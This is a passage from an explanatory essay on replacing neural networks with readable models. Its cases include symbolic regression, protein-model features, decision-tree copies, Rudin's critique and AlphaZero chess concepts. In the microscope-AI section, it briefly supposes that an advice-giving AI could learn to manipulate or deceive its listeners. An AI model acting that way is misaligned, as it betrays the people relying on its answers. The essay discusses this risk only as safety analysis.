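That is a 27% improvement on the hand-made formula, but the comparison was not very demanding. Cranmer and colleagues wrote the hand-made formula themselves, following an older physical argument, and it has three fitted constants while the new one has seven. The new formula also works much like the hand-made one. The fitted value of $k$ is about 20, so doubling the distance multiplies that term by more than a million. In effect, the sum adds up the mass inside a sphere, as the hand-made formula does.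 Some of the gain may come from fitting the sphere's radius to the data instead of fixing it in advance.

Cranmer and colleagues also ran a test on unfamiliar halos. They withheld the densest 20%, trained a new network on the rest and again extracted a formula, which had the same form as before.

| | Error on halos used for training | Error on the hidden, denser halos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
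| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula was much better than the network on the hidden halos, though the network was better on familiar ones. This is some of the best evidence for replacing a network with a formula, since here the formula is both easier to read and safer to use outside the training range. Cranmer and colleagues call it a new law for dark matter, but all the halos came from one simulation, so this experiment didn't test the formula on other simulations or on real observations.

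### Gravity and masses from the solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied a similar method to the solar system, where the answer is known but the data are much closer to reality. They used NASA's positions for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour steps from 1980 to 2013. They trained the network on the first 30 years and tested it on the last three. They did not give it the masses, so it had to learn one number for each body along with the force.

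Lemos and colleagues built a good deal of physics into the network:

- Bodies act on each other in pairs, and the effects add up.
- A body's acceleration is the total force on it divided by its own fixed number, which is Newton's second law.
- The force of A on B is exactly opposite to the force of B on A, which is Newton's third law.
- Only relative positions matter, and no direction is special. (They taught the network the second part by randomly rotating the training data.)

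They also put distances and forces on a logarithmic scale, because both vary enormously across the solar system. The network then had to learn only how the force depends on two masses and the displacement between them.

PySR then tested more than a hundred million formulas against 500 samples of the network's forces. The formula that best balanced accuracy and simplicity was Newton's law of gravitation. The masses the network had learned were off by 9.1% on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The worst estimates were for bodies that barely affect their neighbours, such as Venus, which has no moon whose motion would reveal its mass.

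The formula with refitted masses predicted the three test years about as well as Newton's law with the correct masses, and much better than the network, whose predicted orbits drifted from the true ones after several months. The masses are also a good outside check, since astronomers know them and the training data didn't include them.

Lemos and colleagues describe these data as observations, which is a little generous. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculates the half-hourly positions with models that it fits to observations, and those models already contain the law of gravitation. The test is harder than one on a toy simulation, because the network is given data on only some of the bodies and their masses vary enormously, but it doesn't show that the network can discover gravity from raw measurements.

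Newton's law isn't quite right, either. Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than the law predicts, and explaining this was an early success for Einstein's theory. *Machine Learning for Discovering Effective Interaction Kernels between Celestial Bodies from Ephemerides* (2021), which learned interaction laws from the same laboratory's data, reports a rotation closer to the observed one than Newton's law gives. A search that rewards simplicity can discard small discrepancies like this one, which are sometimes evidence of new physics.

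### Features in protein and genome models

Biologists usually can't draw the right graph in advance, so they work with models trained on huge collections of sequences, much as language models learn from text. To inspect these models, most of them use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal state as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a large dictionary. MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* gives the example of spreading the activity of 480 neurons over 20,000 features. Each neuron responds to many things, and researchers hope each feature will respond to only one.

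Many features match known biology. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) found up to 2,548 readable features per layer in the protein model ESM-2, and matched them to as many as 143 known concepts, such as the sites where proteins bind other molecules. These matches show that the method works, but they add no new biological knowledge.

The features that match no known pattern could be more valuable. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that one major database listed only about 350 short functional patterns in 2025, because finding them in the laboratory is slow. An unmatched feature might be a pattern that nobody has catalogued, or it might be an accident of the training data. Describing the feature doesn't settle which. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that a system based on GPT-5 wrote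 descriptions for all 16,384 features of ESMC, a newer protein model, but those descriptions are guesses until someone tests them.

*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* includes a better check, against laboratory assay results that were not used to train the features. The more positions in a protein at which a mutation silenced a feature, the more the mutation damaged the protein's function in the assays. This confirms that the features as a group carry information about function, but a specific new claim needs its own experiment. For example, *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* recovered known heat-stabilizing parts of nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and proposed new ones that are still candidates.

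Outside tests can also show where a set of features stops being useful. The company Goodfire worked with the Arc Institute, a research organisation, on the genome model Evo 2, and Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* reports a wide range of features that correspond to biological concepts. CAIRN Institute's *Can a DNA Language Model Tell You Where a Gene Starts?* (2026) tested the features on 1,500 pieces of DNA from five species. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, the features scored 1.0 at telling plants from animals. They scored 0.89 in thale cress, 0.55 in humans and 0.50 in mice at telling a gene from the control region in front of it, and 0.51 at telling whether a regulator switches a gene on or off. This is a small test on a small institute's blog, but it suggests that features that are excellent for one biological question can be useless for another.

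### A blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

The best-documented medical case comes from Goodfire, a company that sells the method. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* is about Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model built by Prima Mente, which Goodfire presents as a customer. Its inputs are fragments of DNA that float freely in the blood, along with methylation, the chemical marks that affect which genes are active. Prima Mente had trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

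Goodfire's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades's last layer and traced the Alzheimer's classifier's decisions back to the autoencoder's features. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most. Cancer researchers already used fragment length, but Goodfire found no systematic study of it in Alzheimer's.

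The researchers then tested the idea without Pleiades. They computed seven statistics about fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, and kept the 11 of these 2,478 measurements that were most consistently useful in the training data. They combined the 11 using logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. They did the same with two types of measurement from earlier research, and tested everything on 25 people from a separate group of patients and controls. The score below is the chance that a randomly chosen patient ranks above a randomly chosen person without the disease.

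| Measurements | Score | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

This design is sensible because the final classifier doesn't use the network, so whether fragment length predicts Alzheimer's no longer depends on whether Goodfire read the network correctly. But 25 people is a very small sample. The interval for fragment length runs from slightly better than guessing to nearly perfect, and it overlaps heavily with the interval for methylation, so the claim that fragment length generalizes better is still tentative.

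Goodfire also tested the combined classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51. This may mean the signal is specific to Alzheimer's, as Goodfire suggests, but a classifier that failed to generalize to a new dataset would score the same.

Goodfire acknowledges most of these limits, including that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease, and says that validation in larger groups is under way. It is less careful in its marketing, where its *Life Sciences* page calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The evidence so far supports calling the result a promising hypothesis rather than a major finding.

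### Features that match the textbook but fail the experiment

The clearest documented failure involves Geneformer and scGPT, two models each trained on gene activity in roughly 30 million cells. Biologists would like to use such models to learn which genes control which. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models and found more than 107,000 features. About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's matched known biological categories, but the features contained little information about how genes regulate each other.

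The features also affected the model's output in ways that matched their labels, which is a success by the usual standards of interpretability. When Kendiukhov switched off 50 of Geneformer's features one at a time, the output typically changed more than twice as much for the genes covered by a feature's label as for other genes.

Kendiukhov then compared the features with data from CRISPRi, a technique that turns down one gene at a time in living cells and so reveals cause and effect. The test covered 48 transcription factors, proteins that control the activity of genes. Only three of them produced a feature response specific to the genes they control. Training the autoencoder on cells from several tissues raised the number to five.

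Kendiukhov concludes that the models learned which genes tend to be active together, but very little about which genes control others. The autoencoders left nearly a fifth of the variation in Geneformer's internal state unexplained, so the missing knowledge could in principle be there, but other evidence makes this less likely. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from the models' attention. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, cite a study in which models of this kind did no better than simpler methods at predicting what happens when an experimenter disturbs a gene, which a model that had learned which genes control others should do well.

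The models may still hold other useful knowledge. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT Yields a Method* (2026) reports extracting a compact algorithm for blood-cell development from scGPT and describes it as the first competitive algorithm obtained from a foundation model in this way.

### When extraction from real data works

Posner and colleagues argue that interpretability explains "the *model*, not the *world*", and that researchers can't extract an explanation after training if nothing in the training encouraged the network to form one. The experiments with message size support them, since a single design choice determined whether otherwise similar networks yielded all four tabulated force laws or none. The Alzheimer's case is a partial exception, because the autoencoder found fragment length even though nobody designed Pleiades to reveal it. But fragment length is a single,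 easily measured property, and built-in structure probably matters more when the finding is a relationship between several quantities.

Findings are also easier to extract when there are few quantities to relate. Gravity involves two masses and a displacement, and the halo network needed one number per message. But Geneformer's input averaged about 2,000 genes per cell, any of which might affect the others.

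But researchers have to know the structure before they can build it in. Lemos and colleagues supplied two of Newton's three laws of motion and recovered the law of gravitation. They reasonably argue that all discovery needs some assumptions, but in a new field nobody can be sure which assumptions are right, and a wrong one would limit what the network could find.

An independent check is the one condition that researchers can always aim for. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends treating mechanisms found in a model as hypotheses to test, never as a substitute for evidence from the field itself. The difficulty is mostly practical. Kendiukhov could test the gene models without running new experiments because other researchers had already reduced the activity of thousands of genes and published the results. For a new claim, such data often won't exist, and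 someone will have to run the experiment.

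## How much accuracy is lost when a readable model replaces the network

A network that diagnoses heart disease or plays a video game may not contain a short formula, but researchers can still try to replace it with a readable model. The simplest way is to run the network on many inputs, record its answers, and train the readable model to give the same ones, without using the network's weights. MIPS and the transformer decompilers are meant to recover the algorithm inside a network, whereas a copy only has to behave similarly and may work in a completely different way. Copying therefore always produces a model, whatever the network, but that model may be much less accurate than the original.

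Most copies are decision trees. A decision tree is a flow chart in which each internal node holds a question about the input, such as whether the patient is over 60, and each leaf holds an answer.

### Copying by query

TREPAN is an early method of this kind, which Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, tested on four tasks. It builds a tree as follows:

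1. Run the network on the training examples and replace their labels with the network's answers.
2. Pick the leaf where another question could most improve the match. The measure is the share of inputs that reach the leaf, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
3. Make up new inputs that would reach this leaf, and run the network on them until there are at least 1,000 examples to work with.
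4. Choose the question that best separates the network's answers. It can take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?"
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when nearly all the inputs at each leaf get the same answer or the tree has 15 questions.

TREPAN's main advantage over training a tree on the data is that it can always get more examples by running made-up inputs through the network. Each question splits the data further, and the heart-disease data covered only 303 patients, so an ordinary method soon has to choose questions based on a few dozen of them.

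The other tasks were classifying members of the US Congress by their votes and recognising two kinds of DNA sequence. The copies averaged between 9 and 12 questions, and their accuracy was 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points below the networks'. On heart disease, for example, the network got 84.5% right and the copy 81.8%.

Faithfulness ranged from 86% to 96%. It was lowest for promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. The tree and the network disagreed on 14% of these sequences, but the tree was only 3 points less accurate. Because there are only two possible answers, one of them has to be right whenever they disagree. The tree must therefore have been right in about 40% of the disagreements, and those cases are improvements if it is going to replace the network.

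Images are harder for trees, because a question about a single pixel reveals very little. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used questions that take in the whole image. At each node $i$, the probability of taking the right-hand branch is

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(x \cdot w_i + b_i)\big)$$

where $x$ lists the pixels, $w_i$ holds one weight per pixel, $\sigma$ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how sharp the decision is. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers. Since everything changes smoothly, the same nudging procedure that trains a network can train the whole tree at once.

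The tree learns to copy the network by training on targets that blend the correct label with the network's probabilities. The label for a handwritten 3 is just "3", but the network might also give some probability to 8, from which the tree can learn that the two look alike. After training, the tree replaces the network and classifies each image using the leaf that image is most likely to reach.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the network got 99.21% right and the copy 96.76%. The loss is less than 3 points, but the copy makes four times as many errors. The copy is a decision tree eight levels deep, with 255 questions of 784 weights each, or about 200,000 numbers. To follow one classification, a person has to look at eight of these questions, drawn as pictures. Some of the pictures make sense (in a smaller tree, one separates 3 from 8 by checking for ink that would close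 the loops). The tree is easier to follow than the network, but much harder than a short list of rules.

### Trees that play games, and proofs about them

For control tasks, matching the network on a fixed set of examples isn't enough. A tree that makes one small mistake can end up in a situation the network never got into, where nothing in its training data applies. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed, deals with this by letting the tree play:

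1. Let the network play, and record each situation together with the network's action.
2. Train a tree on these records.
3. Let the tree play, and record what the network would have done in each situation that comes up.
4. Add these records to the rest, and train a new tree that gives more weight to situations where a wrong action is costly.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 (80 rounds in all for the video game Pong), and keep the best tree.

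The weight on a situation $s$ is $V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$, where $V(s)$ is the expected total reward if the network keeps playing and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward if it first takes action $a$. In Pong, the weight is small while the ball is far away and large just before it reaches the paddle. VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to play Pong perfectly, while DAgger, an older method that includes the other steps but not the weighting, needed 7,967.

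| Task | Network's score | Tree's score | Nodes in the tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 200 (the maximum) | 200 | 3 |
| Toy Pong, against a wall | 250 (the maximum) | 250 | 31 |
| Atari Pong | 21 (the maximum) | 21 | 769 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

Bastani and colleagues wanted a tree here so that they could prove that the player never loses. A tree divides all possible situations into a limited number of regions with one action in each, and in toy Pong, once the action is fixed, the next position of the ball and paddle is a linear function of the current one. They could therefore write this claim as a long combination of linear inequalities. Specifically, a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen and isn't moving too slowly will always be on its way back up within 40 steps. They then used Z3, an automatic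 solver, to search for an exception.

Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it, although the tree had played perfectly in 50 test games. The original network didn't make this mistake, so copying it into a tree had introduced the flaw. Bastani and colleagues fixed the problem by adding one question to the tree, and Z3 then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. They had no such proof for the network and couldn't rule out that it had other flaws.

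A second comparison measured how far the inputs can shift before the chosen action changes. In Atari Pong, measuring this for the tree took less than 3 seconds per situation. For the network, Reluplex, then a leading verification tool, took 12 to 649 seconds on four situations, gave less precise answers, and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

The proof for the pole is weaker because it covers only the first ten time steps and uses a simplified version of the physics. Bastani and colleagues also proved that another tree would bring the pole to rest, but they had copied that tree from a conventional controller because neither the network nor the tree copied from it would do this.

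A solver may be able to check a tree that a person can't read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER because people can't work through a deep tree themselves, even though it is always possible to list the rules behind an action. The 9,757-node tree for the half-cheetah is a good example.

### Readable controllers in 2025 and 2026

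The broadest test of copying in control tasks is *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025). They copied expert networks about 40,000 times, as linear formulas, decision trees and very small networks. The copies almost always matched the expert on classic problems such as balancing a pole. On simulated robots and Atari games, they fell short on average, though some did well at Pong and the half-cheetah. None reached the target score on Seaquest, a submarine game whose state takes 180 numbers to describe, compared with 20 for Pong.

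Size limits may explain part of this. The trees could have at most 256 leaves, fewer than VIPER's tree for Pong, and only about 400 of the copies were for Atari games. Kohler and colleagues also found that the best form depended on the task. A tree gave the best balance of score and simplicity on Pong, while a small network did so on a spacecraft-landing task.

More recent work drops the copying and has a language model write the controller. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, a description of the objects on the screen and had it write a Python program that picks the next action. The program played a game, the model saw the record and the score, and it wrote a new version, up to 20 times. One early program for Pong moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and always arrived late. The next version contained this line:

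```python
predicted_ball_y = ball.y + ball.dy * 5   # where the ball will be in 5 steps
```

It also reduced how far off target the paddle could be before moving. The score rose from −8 to +18, out of a possible 21.

Ahmed and colleagues compared these programs with networks trained by PPO, a standard trial-and-error method. Even against networks trained for 20 million steps, the programs scored higher on three of the six Atari games (Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby) and lower on the other three. The programs needed fewer than 60,000 steps on most games. The scores are for the best episode in each run, so they overstate a program's typical performance. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) also reports competitive results from code that language models wrote for the spacecraft-landing task.

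For simulated robots, Ahmed and colleagues had a larger model write the quantities to pay attention to, such as posture and speed, and used random search to set their weights. The half-cheetah controller scored 3,959, close to the score of VIPER's huge tree, although the two experiments may have used different versions of the simulator. The method did badly on the humanoid robot, scoring 473 compared with 1,861 for a planner with access to the true simulator. The robot typically ended up 44 centimetres behind where it started, because the controller got nearly all its points for not falling over.

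### Rudin's case against training the black box

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, call for a readable model from the start. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she mostly argues against using a black box to make decisions and adding a second, simpler model to explain it. Such an explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then equal the original model and nobody would need the original. If the explanation is wrong 10% of the time, a person affected by a decision can't tell whether it is wrong in their case.

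An explanation can also give the right output for the wrong reason. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a secret risk score used in US courts, with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin points out that COMPAS may not use race, since age and criminal record correlate with race and could produce the same pattern.

None of this counts against a copy that replaces the network. Once the tree makes the decisions, its tests are the real reasons for them, and a mismatch with the old network matters only if it makes the decisions worse. Rudin's remark that a perfect explanation would make the original model unnecessary is nearly an argument for replacing it.

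Rudin's other main claim is a bigger challenge to the programme, because it implies that there was no need to train the network. She calls it a "myth" that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict. When the data form a table with meaningful columns, she says, simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Being able to read the models helped much more, because it exposed errors in the data.

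Training the best readable model is a hard search problem, and Rudin's group has built algorithms for it. One of them, CORELS, looks for the list of rules $f$ that minimizes

$$\text{share of training cases } f \text{ gets wrong} \;+\; \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, a rule has to remove at least 1% of the errors to be worth including, where the percentage is of all cases. On criminal records from Broward County, Florida, CORELS found three rules. They predict a new arrest within two years for

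- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and
- anyone with more than three earlier offences,

and no arrest for everyone else. This was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. It's a striking result, but COMPAS is not a neural network. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says it would be readable if it weren't secret. The comparison is therefore better evidence against paying for secret scores than against training networks.

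Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models to exist. Limited data usually can't single out one best model, so many models do almost equally well. The larger that set is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. The argument is plausible for noisy problems like predicting arrests, where even the best model is often wrong. It is weaker where a network is nearly perfect, because few models can match it.

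### The asthma rule

The best-known case for readable models comes from a project in the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe. The aim was to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one data set they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for the much simpler logistic regression. (This is the same ranking score that Goodfire used for its Alzheimer's classifiers.)

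The project also tried a system that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that followed the rule would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home. A standard accuracy test wouldn't have caught the problem, because the asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care.

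The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed, for example among pregnant women, so they used logistic regression and accepted the lower accuracy. Companies sometimes make the same choice. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* reports that a large insurance company chose a less accurate set of rules over a neural network.

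Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a readable model that is more flexible than logistic regression:

$$\text{risk score} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve that shows how one factor, such as age, affects the risk. Each $f_{ij}$ covers a pair of factors and can be viewed as a coloured map. The model, with 46 curves and 10 maps, scored 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two opaque methods. Caruana and colleagues put the old networks' lead over logistic regression on this data set at about 0.02, so the readable model closed most of the gap. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, says the readable model was as accurate as the best of those networks.

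The new model also contained the asthma pattern. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk too, which the team found suspicious for the same reason. A doctor can correct a pattern like this by deleting or redrawing its curve.

A readable copy of a network could have exposed the asthma rule just as well. If the copy had left the rule out, the rule would have had no effect once the copy replaced the network. So the case supports deploying a readable model, however people obtain it.

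### Whether the network is the better searcher

Supporters of extraction can reply to Rudin that a network is worth training even if nobody deploys it, because training one is a better way to find the solution. Tegmark makes this argument about smooth search, and Bastani and colleagues make a similar one, citing research suggesting that deep networks do better because they are easier to train, not because they can represent things that simpler models can't. If so, a readable model copied from a network should be more accurate than one trained directly on the same data.

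For decision trees, it usually is. The table uses the better of the two direct methods that Craven and Shavlik tried. Its last column shows how much of the network's lead the copy kept.

| Task | Tree trained on the data | Tree copied from the network | Network | Share of the lead kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 74.6% | 81.8% | 84.5% | 73% |
| Votes in Congress | 89.2% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 53% |
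| Promoters | 84.4% | 87.6% | 90.6% | 52% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 90.9% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 16% |
| Handwritten digits | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% | 49% |
| Printed letters, from measurements | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% | 17% |

The copy was more accurate in all six comparisons, though the difference for promoters was small enough to be due to chance. Frosst and Hinton saw a similar gain of 2 points in predicting the winner of the board game Connect 4.

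However, the directly trained trees in the first four rows are weak baselines. The older methods choose one question at a time and never revise earlier choices, and Rudin notes that they might use 200 conditions where 5 would do. On protein-coding DNA, one of them produced a tree with 155 questions, while TREPAN's had 10. Newer algorithms search for the best tree overall. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that direct optimization can produce better trees than VIPER's at the same size. A tree is also only one kind of readable model. Craven and Shavlik let their networks have no hidden neurons if that worked best, and such a network is essentially logistic regression. Some of the networks in the table may therefore have been fairly readable already.

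The pneumonia results support the same conclusion. Caruana and colleagues' model learned directly from the data and was nearly as accurate as the networks, so a readable copy of a network would have added little. For tables of meaningful measurements, Rudin's advice to start with a readable model seems right. This is awkward for the original programme, because the Templeton project was intended for probation decisions and risk scores, which use such tables.

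The case for training a network first is stronger in control tasks, where a readable model is hard to train directly. On the pole-balancing task, a method that trains trees by trial and error reached only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 attempts, while VIPER's three-node tree scored the full 200. *SPOT* (2025) notes that finding the best tree for such tasks is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every case. Using a network also has some theoretical support. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that turns certain networks into decision trees faster than the best known methods for learning a tree from data or queries. But the algorithm has to look inside the network, which TREPAN and VIPER don't do.

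Ahmed and colleagues' results support the reply in a different way. A language model wrote their programs instead of copying them from a network trained on the games. The language model is itself a network, and it could use whatever it had already learned about bouncing balls and Python. If language models keep getting better at writing such programs, many control problems may no longer require training a network for one task and then copying it.

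### Images and language

Accuracy falls much further when the input isn't a short list of meaningful quantities. Handwritten digits are among the easiest image problems, but the copy still made four times as many errors as the network. On the printed letters, the copy was 15 points less accurate, even though its input was measurements already taken from the images.

Most of the readable controllers avoid this problem because they don't take the screen image as input. VIPER's tree for Pong received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, and the programs in *Code to Control* received a list of objects. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* notes that recent work often assumes a neural network will extract the objects from the image. A proof that the tree never misses the ball would then depend on a black-box network locating the ball correctly.

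Rudin accepts that readability has to mean something different for images, since a rule about a few pixels makes no sense. Her group proposes a network that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of its training photographs. It classifies a bird as a clay-colored sparrow, for example, because the bird's head and throat resemble those of clay-colored sparrows in the training photographs. These networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were based on. People can see which comparisons led to the answer, but ordinary network layers still determine what counts as similar, so people can't inspect most of the computation.

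Large language models are harder to replace. Nobody has converted one into a decision tree or a list of rules that writes comparable text. Researchers have instead looked for readable substitutes for individual parts of these models.

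## Whether people can learn what a network knows

People might learn from a network even when nobody can turn it into a formula or a decision tree. Doctors and chess players know many things they couldn't write down as rules, so a person could in principle learn what a network has learned without anyone expressing it in code.

In microscope AI, a proposal associated with Chris Olah, who worked on interpretability at OpenAI when it first circulated, people would train a network, study its insides with interpretability tools, and then act on what they learned. The network would never make decisions or give advice. It would help people see patterns in the data, much as a microscope helps them see cells. Nick Cammarata coined the name. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote about Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019) after a long exchange with him, but warned that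 the post was his own interpretation.

The claimed safety advantage is that nobody relies on the network's outputs. A system that gives advice could learn to choose answers for their effect on the listener, and so come to manipulate or deceive. A network that people only inspect doesn't need to model how they will use its outputs. Training might still produce a network that models this, so people would have to check.

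The main objection to microscope AI is that it is slow. People have to understand something before they can act on it, and a competitor who lets the network act doesn't have to wait. Microscope AI also needs interpretability tools that work on the most capable networks, and those tools don't exist yet. Even with perfect tools, some of what a network knows might be too complicated for a person to learn. Experiments can test this last worry, and the most direct ones so far used chess.

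### Human ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games, and became far stronger than any person. Its neural network rates the possible moves and estimates who is winning. A search procedure uses these ratings to explore lines of play many moves ahead.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in the network. They used probes, which are simple formulas trained to predict something from a network's internal state. If a probe can predict from that state whether a player still has both bishops, for example, then the state contains that information. They probed for a broad range of concepts and found many of them, although no one had taught them to AlphaZero. They also mapped when in training, and in which layers, each one appeared.

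This is encouraging for microscope AI, since people would have trouble learning from a network that had nothing in common with human thinking. But researchers can only probe for concepts they already have, so this method couldn't reveal new ones.

### Searching for ideas that people don't have

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, set out to find new concepts and teach them to top players. (The work appeared in the journal PNAS in 2025.) They assumed that AlphaZero represents a concept as a direction in its internal state, and that it prefers one line of play to another because of some concept. To find the direction $v$, they solved

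$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ at every step } t.$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the internal state $t$ moves into the line that AlphaZero chose, and $z_t^{-}$ is the state at the same point in a worse line that it considered. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the chosen line as in the worse one at every move. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) Minimizing $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, sets most of them to zero and so keeps the concept simple. The researchers wanted concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, so they used only positions where two versions of it, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

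Many of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters.

The first filter was teachability. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. A concept passed if training on its positions helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

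The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's internal states for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived both filters.

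The novelty filter is weaker than it sounds, because it compares how AlphaZero's network represents two samples of games. A concept that strong players know well could pass if they seldom reach positions that call for it.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, which puts them among the best players in the world. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper reports percentages, and the counts below follow from the number of puzzles:

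| Grandmaster | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one puzzle, for example, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which invited Black to chase it away with a pawn, then brought it back to the natural square. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king, so the detour is useful even though it looks like a waste of time. In one line, White can then come out ahead by giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that loses without the detour. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the move "clever". This player had solved none of the four puzzles for that concept beforehand and solved two of the four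 new ones afterwards.

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. But the sample is tiny, and the fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle than before. If the training had done nothing and each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would still have improved one time in 16.

The bigger problem is that there was no control group. The puzzles before and after were different, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their difficulty may have varied, so the second set may have been easier. The players may also have picked up AlphaZero's general style and started to look for odd, quiet moves, without learning any particular concept. When the researchers taught networks, they controlled for this by training some on random AlphaZero positions. Training on one concept also improved play on random positions, though by less. A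 group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions would have provided the same comparison for people.

Scoring by agreement with AlphaZero may also somewhat understate what players learned. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but chose another, and got no credit.

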